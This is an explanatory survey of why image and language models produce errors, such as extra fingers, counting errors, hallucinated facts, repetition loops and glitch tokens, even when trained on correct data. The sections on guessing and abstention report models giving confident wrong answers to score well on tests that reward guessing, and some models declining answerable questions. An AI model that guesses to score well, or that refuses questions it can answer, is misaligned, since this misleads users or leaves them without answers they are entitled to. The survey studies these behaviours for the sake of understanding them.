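A generated image can break a rule that holds in every training image even when each small patch resembles part of some training image. For example, a generated pair of trousers may have three legs, each of which looks ordinary, so a viewer has to count them to notice the error. One explanation is that the network draws each part of the picture with too little information about the rest.

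### The best that a local network can do

Convolutional networks cannot represent the ideal diffusion program, which only copies its training images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) calculated what such a network should produce instead. They start from two properties of these networks. Locality means each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels. Translation equivariance means shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere.

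The ideal program compares the whole noisy image with each whole training image. A local program can only compare neighbourhoods, so each pixel $p$ gets its own set of weights. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then

$$\hat x_0[p]=\sum_u w_u(p)\,u_{\text{centre}},\qquad w_u(p)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t[\Omega_p]-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

where $\Omega_p$ is the neighbourhood of $p$, and $u$ runs over patches of the training images. If the program is local but not equivariant, $u$ includes only patches from the same position as $p$. If it is both, $u$ includes patches from every position. Kamb and Ganguli call the second version the equivariant local score machine. It needs no training, because a program can calculate the sum directly from the training images. Equivariance without locality would allow very little novelty, since the output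 would always be a shifted copy of a training image.

As the noise falls, a single training patch gains almost all the weight at each pixel. The patches for distant pixels can come from different training images, so the finished image is a mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, each finished pixel has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

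Their simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and the other entirely white, and neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels. In a finished picture, each pixel only has to match the majority colour of the 3 by 3 block around it. Black and white bands at least two pixels wide meet this condition, and so do a huge number of irregular blotches. Both training images are a single colour, but the machine cannot enforce that rule across the whole picture.

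### Three-legged trousers

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their machine and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the pictures one by one. They used two network designs and four collections of small images of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and animals, and celebrity faces. The median $r^2$, the share of the variation in pixel values that the theory accounts for, was about 0.9 or higher in every case. They fitted one quantity to the networks, the width of the neighbourhood at each noise level.

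The U-Net design matched the version without equivariance better on faces. Its view can extend to the edges of the picture, which reveal each pixel's position, and eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the face collection. The ResNet design has a view of at most 17 pixels in images 32 pixels wide, and its faces had less structure.

The neighbourhood a trained network uses is wide at high noise and shrinks as the picture becomes clearer, to less than about 5 pixels across late in the process. Parts of a garment further apart than this then develop separately, and nothing at that stage keeps the number of legs at two. The networks trained on clothing produced trousers with too many or too few legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. The machine produced the same errors when started from the same noise.

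Drawing parts independently can often produce the wrong number of them, even when the average is right. Suppose a hand has six places where a finger could form, and one forms at each place with probability 5/6, independently of the others. The average number of fingers is five, as in real hands, but only 40 per cent of the hands have exactly five, and 33 per cent have six.

Real networks coordinate their parts better than this, because neighbourhoods overlap and information can pass from one to the next over many steps. Neogi and Iqbal found that in convolutional models, near the start of denoising, the information two pixels share grows as it would under Brownian motion, so $\bar\alpha_t$ has to increase fourfold for coordination to reach twice as far.

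The explanation also depends on when the view narrows. If the number of legs is settled while the view is still wide, narrowing it later won't add any. Extra limbs must therefore come from cases where the layout is still ambiguous when the view narrows. Researchers could test this by widening the view only in the late steps and counting the limbs.

### What attention changes

Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which let the output at each position depend on every other position. This violates the theory's assumption of locality, but the theory still partly predicts what these models produce. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their machine with a publicly available U-Net that has attention layers, the median $r^2$ on 100 images was 0.77, versus 0.48 for a program that only copies training images.

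Some of the network's pictures were incoherent and closely resembled the machine's mosaics, while others were coherent and looked little like them. In the largest group, the network seemed to have turned the mosaic into a coherent object, often by sharpening a foreground shape and smoothing the background. Attention therefore appears to provide some of the coordination that local filters lack.

But a network that can use distant information may not learn to use it. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on pictures of symbols that follow a rule. In one set, each picture shows a row of 8 or 16 parentheses, with an even number of left ones and an even number of right ones. A U-Net with attention soon drew clear parentheses, but half of its rows broke the rule, the same rate as random choice.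 It never did better with 16 parentheses. With 8, it eventually reproduced training images, but a quarter of its outputs still broke the rule.

Another set contains pictures of four digits in which the top two add up to the same number as the bottom two. There are 670 such combinations, and the group kept 200 of them out of training. A transformer, which can use the whole picture at every layer, obeyed the rule in about 90 per cent of its outputs, compared with 20.6 per cent for the U-Net. But fewer than 0.5 per cent of either model's outputs were correct combinations from outside the training set. The transformer had mostly memorized the training combinations instead of learning the rule.

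Lu and colleagues measured how local each model was by calculating how strongly the output in one region responds to each part of the input. Their local dependency ratio is the share of the total squared response that comes from the region itself. When the region is one of four digits, a network that used the whole picture evenly would have a ratio of 0.25. The U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio also started high and fell only when the model began to memorize.

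The parentheses example shows why training can favour a local solution. To predict one symbol in a row of eight, a network must use all seven others. If it uses only six, the symbol is still equally likely to be left or right, so using a little more of the row brings no improvement. For a simple two-layer network with small initial weights, Lu and colleagues prove that early training on such rules makes each output depend almost entirely on its own part of the input. Once an output depends entirely on its own part, training cannot undo this.

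The proof does not cover fingers, which are an easier case than parentheses because the position of one finger is a strong clue to where the next should be. But the group found high local dependence when two large models, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, generated pictures containing text, so the tendency is not limited to small networks.

### Counting fingers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured how often models produce the wrong number of things. They built three training sets with known counts:

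- 30,000 simple pictures of a triangle, a square and a pentagon, with at most one of each and at least one shape in total.
- 30,000 rendered pictures of a mug, an apple and a clock on a wooden table, under the same rule.
- 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers, from Afifi's collection and two public websites.

An output is a counting hallucination if it is clear enough to count and the count breaks the rule. For the shapes and objects, empty pictures also qualify, so those error rates cover omissions as well as duplicates. For the hands, one program rejected images that were too distorted to count, and another then counted the fingertips. Three people checked 500 images and found the first program over 96 per cent accurate and the second over 99 per cent. But a hand with two thumbs and three other fingers passes this test, so the results understate anatomical errors.

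The group trained the shapes model from scratch, but the models for objects and hands had already been trained to generate celebrity portraits. The hand model's training images therefore included more than the 5,050 photographs, although portraits are an unlikely source of six-fingered hands.

The original sampling method goes through all 1,000 noise levels and adds a little fresh noise at each. Fast solvers take fewer, larger steps and add none. A first-order solver treats the direction of change as constant during a step, while a second-order solver corrects for how it changes. The table gives percentages of all outputs, except in the last column, which is calculated from the two before it:

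| Sampling | Shapes: wrong count | Objects: wrong count | Hands: wrong count | Hands: too distorted | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 25 steps | 3.47 | 9.95 | 12.95 | 18.06 | 15.8 |
| First-order, 50 steps | 2.79 | 9.27 | 13.85 | 12.51 | 15.8 |
| First-order, 100 steps | 2.32 | 8.90 | 14.55 | 10.63 | 16.3 |
| Second-order, 25 steps | 3.81 | 8.19 | 14.48 | 9.33 | 16.0 |
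| Second-order, 50 steps | 2.86 | 7.95 | 15.99 | 7.22 | 17.2 |
| Second-order, 100 steps | 2.24 | 7.89 | 15.43 | 8.94 | 16.9 |
| Original method, 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 4.99 | 10.75 | 2.39 | 11.0 |

With the fast solvers, more steps reduced errors on shapes and objects but usually increased them on hands. Fu and colleagues suggest that the additional steps overfit local inconsistencies. The last column suggests a simpler reason for much of the increase. With more steps, fewer hands are too distorted to count, and some of the newly countable hands have the wrong number of fingers. Among countable hands, the error rate with the first-order solver barely changes between 25 and 100 steps.

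The original method did best on every set. It differs from the fast solvers in both the number of steps and the fresh noise, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. Starting from a heavily noised training image instead of pure noise also helped with the fast solvers, but mainly on the shapes.

### Why image-quality scores miss the error

FID, the usual measure of image quality, did not reliably track the rate of wrong counts. Among the fast-solver settings for hands, the one with the best FID (23.42, where lower is better) also had the highest rate of wrong counts. Fu and colleagues found that FID correlated positively with wrong counts for objects and negatively for hands. Its correlation with severe distortion, by contrast, was above 0.88 in every setting. It is plausible that FID would miss a sixth finger, because the extra finger has the same skin and texture as the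 other five and so should barely change the statistics behind FID.

The same pattern appeared when the group generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large text-to-image model. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can check its training images, so the group counted only hands with six or more fingers as errors.

Fu and colleagues then trained a model to generate each hand together with a mask, a silhouette of the hand. A silhouette is simpler than a photograph, and models had made fewer counting errors on simple objects. With the fast solvers, wrong counts fell from 13–16 per cent to 10–11 per cent, and severe distortions from 7–18 per cent to 2–5 per cent. FID worsened from 23–30 to 32–38, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected the model that made fewer errors. Longer training may explain part of the improvement, since the new model trained for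 120,000 steps and the original for 80,000.

The method worked less well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model that the group had further trained on the hand photographs. Wrong counts fell at 25 and 50 sampling steps, for instance from 33.6 to 28.4 per cent with the first-order solver at 25 steps. At 100 steps they rose from 36.3 to 41.5 per cent.

### Too many ways to vary

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometry of a model's outputs to look for extra fingers. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, but a picture of a hand can change in far fewer ways and still show a hand. For example, the skin can be darker or the wrist can turn. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of independent directions in which it can vary while remaining among the model's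 possible outputs. Sobieski and colleagues propose that hallucinations occur where the model has added directions that the real data lack, such as a varying number of fingers.

A diffusion model can estimate the number of directions in which valid images vary. Suppose an image has two pixels that are always equally bright, so valid images form a line when one pixel's brightness is plotted against the other's. If a little noise pushes an image off the line, the network can detect and remove that part of the noise. It can't detect noise along the line, because that noise only produces another valid image. At very low noise, the expected squared error of the noise estimate is therefore about 1, which is the number of directions in which valid images vary.

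In a test on 128 generated hands, this estimate separated good hands from bad ones better than trajectory variance, the filter that Aithal and colleagues proposed. It also did better than a direct measure of instability, which is how much the results differ when the image is generated 32 more times with slightly changed starting noise. The direct measure is high if an output changes quickly in any direction, including legitimate ones such as skin tone.

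The group's remedy, Intrinsic Quenching, lowers the estimated dimension during a short interval late in sampling. It leaves an image alone if its dimension is already below a threshold. People who did not know which method had produced each image then marked the structural errors:

| Images | Errors with ordinary sampling (%) | Errors with Intrinsic Quenching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3 | 9.0 |
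| Human faces | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Animal faces | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3 | 10.2 |
| Simple shapes | 25.8 | 9.4 |

The rate for hands includes deformed fingers, so it cannot be compared with Fu and colleagues' rate of wrong counts. The difference for animal faces is within the margin of error. FID again did not reflect the improvement in hands and worsened slightly, from 16.3 to 16.6. Dynamic Guidance did not improve hands here, although it had in the tests by Triaridis and colleagues.

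Sobieski and colleagues also tried the method on brain scans reconstructed from simulated low-dose X-ray data, where an invented structure could mislead a doctor. The average precision of an automatic haemorrhage detector rose from 0.27 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 on the original scans.

The method worked less well on Stable Diffusion XL. With a prompt that the group picked because it often gave bad hands, the error rate fell from 77.1 to 53.1 per cent on 64 images. No single setting worked for every picture. A hand in front of an elaborate background can have a high dimension without an error, so a high dimension is a less reliable sign of a hallucination in varied images.

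### Do the explanations conflict?

Interpolation, excessive locality and spurious directions make different predictions:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Where errors should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | The score changes too gradually between clusters | Between two kinds of training image | A sharper score between clusters, or more training data |
| Excessive locality | Distant parts develop separately | Wherever a rule connects distant parts | A wider view late in sampling, and training that makes the network use it |
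| Spurious directions | Outputs vary in ways that real images do not | Where small changes in the noise have unusual effects | Suppressing the extra directions |

Interpolation and excessive locality are separate mechanisms, because each can occur without the other. In the experiments with bell curves on a number line, each example is a single number with no distant parts, so locality cannot explain the stray samples. With one black and one white training image, the local score machine produces bands of pure black and white, whereas averaging the two images would give grey. The machine also has no internal layers in which more abstract blending could take place.

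Spurious directions could arise from either mechanism. Outputs can vary along the path between two clusters if the model fills the gap, and two parts that are connected in the data can vary separately if the model draws them independently. Local intrinsic dimension therefore describes the fault in the outputs more than it explains how the network produced them. The success of Intrinsic Quenching doesn't identify the mechanism either, because Sobieski and colleagues show that lowering the dimension pushes samples towards peaks of probability, which would also correct interpolation.

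Both mechanisms are plausible for hands. A blend of two poses could show fingers from each, and a network that uses only nearby pixels could add a finger without taking the others into account. The evidence on extra limbs supports the local mechanism more directly, since the local score machine reproduced individual errors from the same noise, but only in small pictures of clothing.

The two mechanisms differ most in whether more data would help. More photographs of five-fingered hands should make the score between poses more accurate, but they would not enlarge the area of the image that a network uses to draw each part.

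### Error rates in recent measurements

*Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models with 500 prompts. The prompts covered individual body parts, meaningful gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and full-body poses. Gemini 3 Pro, an AI model, found anatomical errors in 41.7 per cent of the images from FLUX.1-dev, released in 2024, and in 87.3 per cent of those from Stable Diffusion XL, released in 2023.

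These rates are high, but the prompts concentrate on difficult anatomy, and newer models may do better. The judge's verdicts also matched people's in only 82 per cent of cases. If the same held for the FLUX.1-dev images, the rate by human judgement could be anywhere from about 24 to 60 per cent.

In the same experiment, further training on anatomically correct pictures alone reduced FLUX.1-dev's error rate only to 39.1 per cent. Li and colleagues then trained the model to favour the correct picture in each of more than 10,000 pairs, where the other picture was nearly identical but had a damaged body part. This reduced the rate to 28.9 per cent. The damaged pictures provided information missing from the correct ones about what to avoid.

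Human judgements also show that people are harder to draw than other subjects. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 participants examined 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Most participants found no defect in 136 images of objects and scenes, but in only 18 images of people and hands. These figures cover every kind of defect, including an unrealistic style, so they do not give a rate of anatomical errors. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) is a test set of generated images selected for their conspicuous defects. The defects are most often in hands and limbs, but because of how the images were selected, this does not give a rate either.

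Error rates are hard to compare across tests because the tests define errors differently. *ArtifactLens* (2026) notes that one benchmark counts only extra or missing body parts, so a badly deformed hand with five fingers would pass. Automatic judges add uncertainty too. *TerraVis* (2026) describes an image, generated by the newer model FLUX.2-dev, of children with distorted hands and arms. An automated evaluation gave it a perfect score, but all three human raters gave it the lowest possible score. Human ratings can also be inconsistent. For one image from Nano Banana Pro, another recent generator, they ranged across the full scale, from 1 to 5.

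## False or broken text learned from correct text

A language model trained on text with no mistakes can still make false statements, get stuck repeating a phrase, or behave erratically when a particular string appears in its input. False statements come largely from gaps in what the text covers. Repetition comes from small learning errors that some decoding methods magnify, and erratic behaviour comes from vocabulary entries that almost never appeared in training.

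### Predicting text and stating facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well must give them some probability. But nearly every such sentence the model invents will be false, because nobody can infer what a stranger ate from other text. Kalai and Vempala call these facts arbitrary, unlike the facts of arithmetic, which follow rules a model can learn.

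Their theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. It also assumes that each document is drawn independently from the source and contains at most one fact, and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The model must also be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that probability in real text. Under these conditions, the model's rate of false statements cannot be much lower than the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

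### Writing is harder than judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a more general bound by using the model as a judge of text. Suppose every plausible output is either valid, and so belongs to a set $V$, or an error, and so belongs to $E$. A test draws half of its items from the training source, which yields only valid ones, and half at random from the errors. The judge accepts an item if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the judge's share of wrong verdicts, the model's own error rate satisfies

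$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the source's output that lie above the threshold.

The proof counts the judge's mistakes. If a fraction $s$ of all errors lie above the threshold, the model generates them at a rate of at least $s$, since each has a probability above $1/|E|$. If a fraction $m$ of the source's output lies below the threshold, at least $m-\delta$ of the model's output does too. Valid items below the threshold make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, because each has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less, and the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives an error rate of at least $s+m-|V|/|E|-\delta$, and $s+m$ is twice the judge's error rate because each fraction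 applies to half of the test.

A calibrated model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones must generate some false ones. The argument does not depend on the network's design or on its generating text one token at a time.

### Birthdays that appear once

Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model has no basis for judging one that its training text never mentioned. Its error rate then depends on how often the source produces birthdays missing from that text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate such frequencies. If we remove one example at random from the training text, the rest lacks its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once. So the share of examples whose fact appears only once approximates the chance that the next example from the source will contain a new fact.

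Let $\text{sr}$ (the singleton rate) be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. Let $E_c$ be the set of wrong answers to question $c$. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

If the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20 per cent. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the next term in the bound subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and the term after that subtracts about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least 18 per cent of birthday questions wrong. With only a million statements the bound is 7.7 per cent, and it approaches 19.5 per cent as the number grows. Kalai and colleagues simplify this to a rule of thumb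 that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, the expected error rate is at least 20 per cent. They also prove that a calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate to about 20.1 per cent in the 100-million case, so the bound could not be much higher.

The original 2023 theorem gives no information about birthdays because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, that term is 0.82. The theorem works for facts about people's lunches, which have far more false possibilities.

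The 20 per cent applies to base models, which have been through pretraining only, and not to finished chat products. It also assumes that questions about each person come up as often as the source mentions that person. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many birthdays the text leaves out. A model can memorize those birthdays, so its errors need not concern them. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong.

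Removing falsehoods from the training text prevents a model from copying them, which is worthwhile because copied errors add to those covered by the bound. But the bound is derived for training text without falsehoods, so removing them cannot lower it. Deleting documents can even raise it, because a fact that loses all but one of its mentions becomes a singleton.

### False statements that the bound does not explain

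Models also invent citations, and a court fined lawyers \$5,000 for submitting research that cited non-existent cases. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. Most articles are listed in several places, such as indexes and their authors' CVs, so few references appear only once in the training data. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store many other things besides titles.

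Some models are also too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues consider a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, and two prompts that differ in their first word: "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases, so it must get at least half of the endings wrong, however many correct sentences it is trained on.

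A more recent model, DeepSeek-V3, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models receive words as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so they have no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, the data did not cause DeepSeek-V3's error.

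### Abstaining and calibration

The bound does not make errors inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never makes errors, but it isn't calibrated.

Suppose a model gives the correct birthday for everyone whose birthday is in its training text and abstains on the others. All of its output lies above the threshold, but only about 80 per cent of the source's output does, because the other 20 per cent consists of birthdays absent from that text. The difference, $\delta$, is about 0.2, and the theorem's bound falls to zero. Pretraining discourages this solution, since a model that gives zero probability to the true but unseen birthdays has an infinite loss. Guessing evenly among 365 dates gives a finite loss of 5.9 nats on each unseen birthday.

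Could a model give up calibration and go on answering? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this would not help. Suppose at most $K$ of the $|U|$ statements missing from the training text are true, and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Each then has at most a $K/|U|$ chance of being true. If a model devotes a share $g$ of its output to unseen statements, its expected rate of false statements is at least

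$$g\left(1-\frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

For birthdays, $K/|U|$ is 1/365, so almost every new statement is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training text reduces these errors only if it reduces $g$. The result does not cover statements that a model can derive, such as a sum it has never seen, because the model can use a learned rule to tell which ones are true.

Calibration alone is therefore a poor guide to how honest a model is. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a side effect of reducing hallucinations, whereas Vempala, in a later talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames post-training for encouraging confident guesses. Both can happen, because a model can lose calibration by abstaining more often than is typical of its training text or by being overconfident.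 Kalai and colleagues propose a different requirement, behavioural calibration, under which a model answers only if its confidence meets a threshold set by the user.

### Tests that reward guessing

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. It was a finished chat model, so pretraining alone does not explain why it still guessed. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

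They recommend stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence $q$ then expects to score

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $q>t$. At $t=0.9$ a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing a birthday would be a very bad bet.

Longer reasoning does not remove the need to abstain. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves that if $m$ answers are equally likely and a model has $I$ nats of information about which is right, its rate of false answers is at least its answer rate minus $(I+\ln 2)/\ln m$. If a model has no information about people's birthdays and always answers, it must be wrong at least 88 per cent of the time, however long it reasons. If it answers 30 per cent of the questions, it must give false answers to at least 18 per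 cent of all the questions.

Abstention reduces errors in practice, but models can decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave correct descriptions for 38.8 per cent of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30 per cent and Gemma on 59 per cent, because Llama declined far more often. But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which limits their usefulness. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructing GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked good evidence reduced hallucinations to zero in a 50-question test, but the model also declined 10 per cent of the questions it could have answered.

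### Error rates in 2026

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a factual test that deducts points for wrong answers. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

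A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57 per cent, but a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37 per cent of all the questions wrongly. The hallucination rate was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

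Newer models do better, though their scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones because the questions changed in October 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but its net score of 46 is lower than Carbon's 54. The net score appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Fable 5.1 answered about 22 per cent of questions wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59 per cent correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports a significant reduction in hallucinations for that OpenAI model.

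HalluHard, a test from early 2026, uses three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without web search and 30 per cent with it. On research questions, search reduced the share of its references that pointed to non-existent sources from 38.6 to 7 per cent, and the share of its claims that the cited source did not support from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. Looking up a reference is easier than reporting its contents accurately. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the other leading model in the test, both now have successors.

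### Repetition loops

A decoding method picks each new token from the probabilities that the model predicts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling at temperature $T$ draws one at random after changing each probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier tokens. Suppose a model has started to repeat a sentence of 20 tokens, and at each step it assigns probability 0.9 to the token that continues the repetition and 0.1 to one that breaks it. With the same model and training text, the chance of another complete repetition is 12 per cent at $T=1$, 78 per cent at $T=0.5$ and 100 per cent with greedy decoding.

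Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, credit a 2019 paper by Holtzman and colleagues with drawing broad attention to repetitive output. Holtzman's group showed that low temperatures and beam search, which looks for the most probable whole continuation, tend to produce generic, repetitive text. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95 per cent. Later research found that repetition in a model's output was correlated with repetition in its training corpus, so cleaning the corpus does help with this problem. Looping also became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved.

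Looping returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Pipis and colleagues gave open models problems from a mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it had learned from, looped in 4 per cent. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned QwQ-32B's distribution perfectly, it would loop no more often than QwQ-32B, so most of its loops must come from errors in learning.

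In a small experiment, Pipis and colleagues showed how such an error can arise. They trained models on walks through a graph in which the walker at a junction takes the correct one of five paths 70 per cent of the time and returns to the start 30 per cent of the time. The model has difficulty learning which path is correct. If it cannot tell them apart, the best it can do is split the 70 per cent evenly, giving each path 14 per cent, which makes returning to the start the most probable choice. Greedy decoding then returns to the start every time, although the correct path was the most likely choice in the training data.

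Loops also occur when no choice is hard to learn. If several next steps are equally good, a slight error makes the model give one of them a higher probability, and it tends to be the same one whenever a similar situation comes up. Greedy decoding then picks that step every time, even if its probability is only slightly higher.

Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen, because the model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it repeats the phrase. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured how much the internal state of two small older models differed from one cycle to the next. The difference between successive cycles shrank from the second cycle to the sixth in 33 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and in all 35 in Pythia-160M.

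A higher temperature breaks most loops but does not correct the model's probabilities. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, the small OpenThinker models largely stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote longer responses than their teacher. The group therefore calls temperature a stopgap and recommends changes to training that would reduce the errors themselves.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

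Before training a language model, developers choose its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which a tokenizer splits all text. They usually build this list by merging sequences of characters that often occur together in a collection of text. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, and it learns useful values for these numbers from training text that contains the token. If a string is common in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text, the vocabulary has a token for it, but the model never learns what that token means.

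*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes how a "glitch token" in a prompt can lead to erratic, incoherent or policy-violating output. The best-known glitch token is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that had its own entry in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. This problem is separate from the broader misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause.

Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a method for finding undertrained tokens by comparing their embeddings with those of tokens known to be unused. *MUTANT* (2025) applied the method by adding dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text, averaging their embeddings and searching for the real tokens closest to that average. It compared two tokenizers that were built on the same corpus and shared the first 90 per cent of their vocabularies. One filled the rest with more word pieces and the other with sequences of several words.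 The tokenizer with multi-word sequences left far fewer suspect tokens, so a mismatch between the tokenizer's corpus and the model's training text is not the only cause of undertrained tokens.

The building procedure itself can leave tokens unused. Before creating a token for a long name, it creates tokens for parts of the name, and these may rarely be used once the whole name has its own token. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three models for writing computer code. In StarCoder2, 44 per cent of the undertrained tokens were variable names or parts of them, which the paper attributes to vocabularies that fit a few large code repositories too closely. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most undertrained tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

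All of these strings can come from correct text or working code, so removing errors from the training data would not prevent the problem. Filtering can even cause it when developers build the vocabulary from raw web text and then filter that text before training, because some tokens may lose nearly all their occurrences. Building the vocabulary from the filtered text avoids this. For a model that is already trained, *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected string into different tokens, which leaves the model unchanged.

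## Harmful outputs combined or inferred from harmless examples

A text-to-image model that has learned what avocados and chairs look like can draw a chair shaped like an avocado, even if no training image shows one. This is composition, which means combining features the model learned separately. A language model trained on the distances between an unnamed city and many other cities may be able to name the city. This is inference, in which a model acquires a fact or a way of behaving that many examples together imply but none states.

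Composition and inference can both lead from acceptable examples to an unacceptable output. Developers want models to have these abilities, and a better model would use them more reliably, so improving a model can make this kind of bad output more likely. Checkerboard patterns, extra fingers and invented birthdays can also come from acceptable examples, but they are errors, and a model that learned its source better would produce fewer of them.

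### Testing with held-out combinations

Researchers test composition by listing every combination of a few attributes, training a model on some combinations and requesting the rest. Each value must appear in training so that only the combinations requested in the test are unfamiliar. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026), for example, combines ten digits with four digit colours and four background colours, and withholds 40 of the 160 combinations.

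*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) used images that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), giving eight classes. The 5,000 training images came from four of these classes, the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one attribute. Three of the four held-out classes differ from the nearest training class in one attribute, and the small blue triangle differs in two. Separate classifiers estimated the probabilities that each generated image had the right shape, colour and size, and the product of the three was the score.

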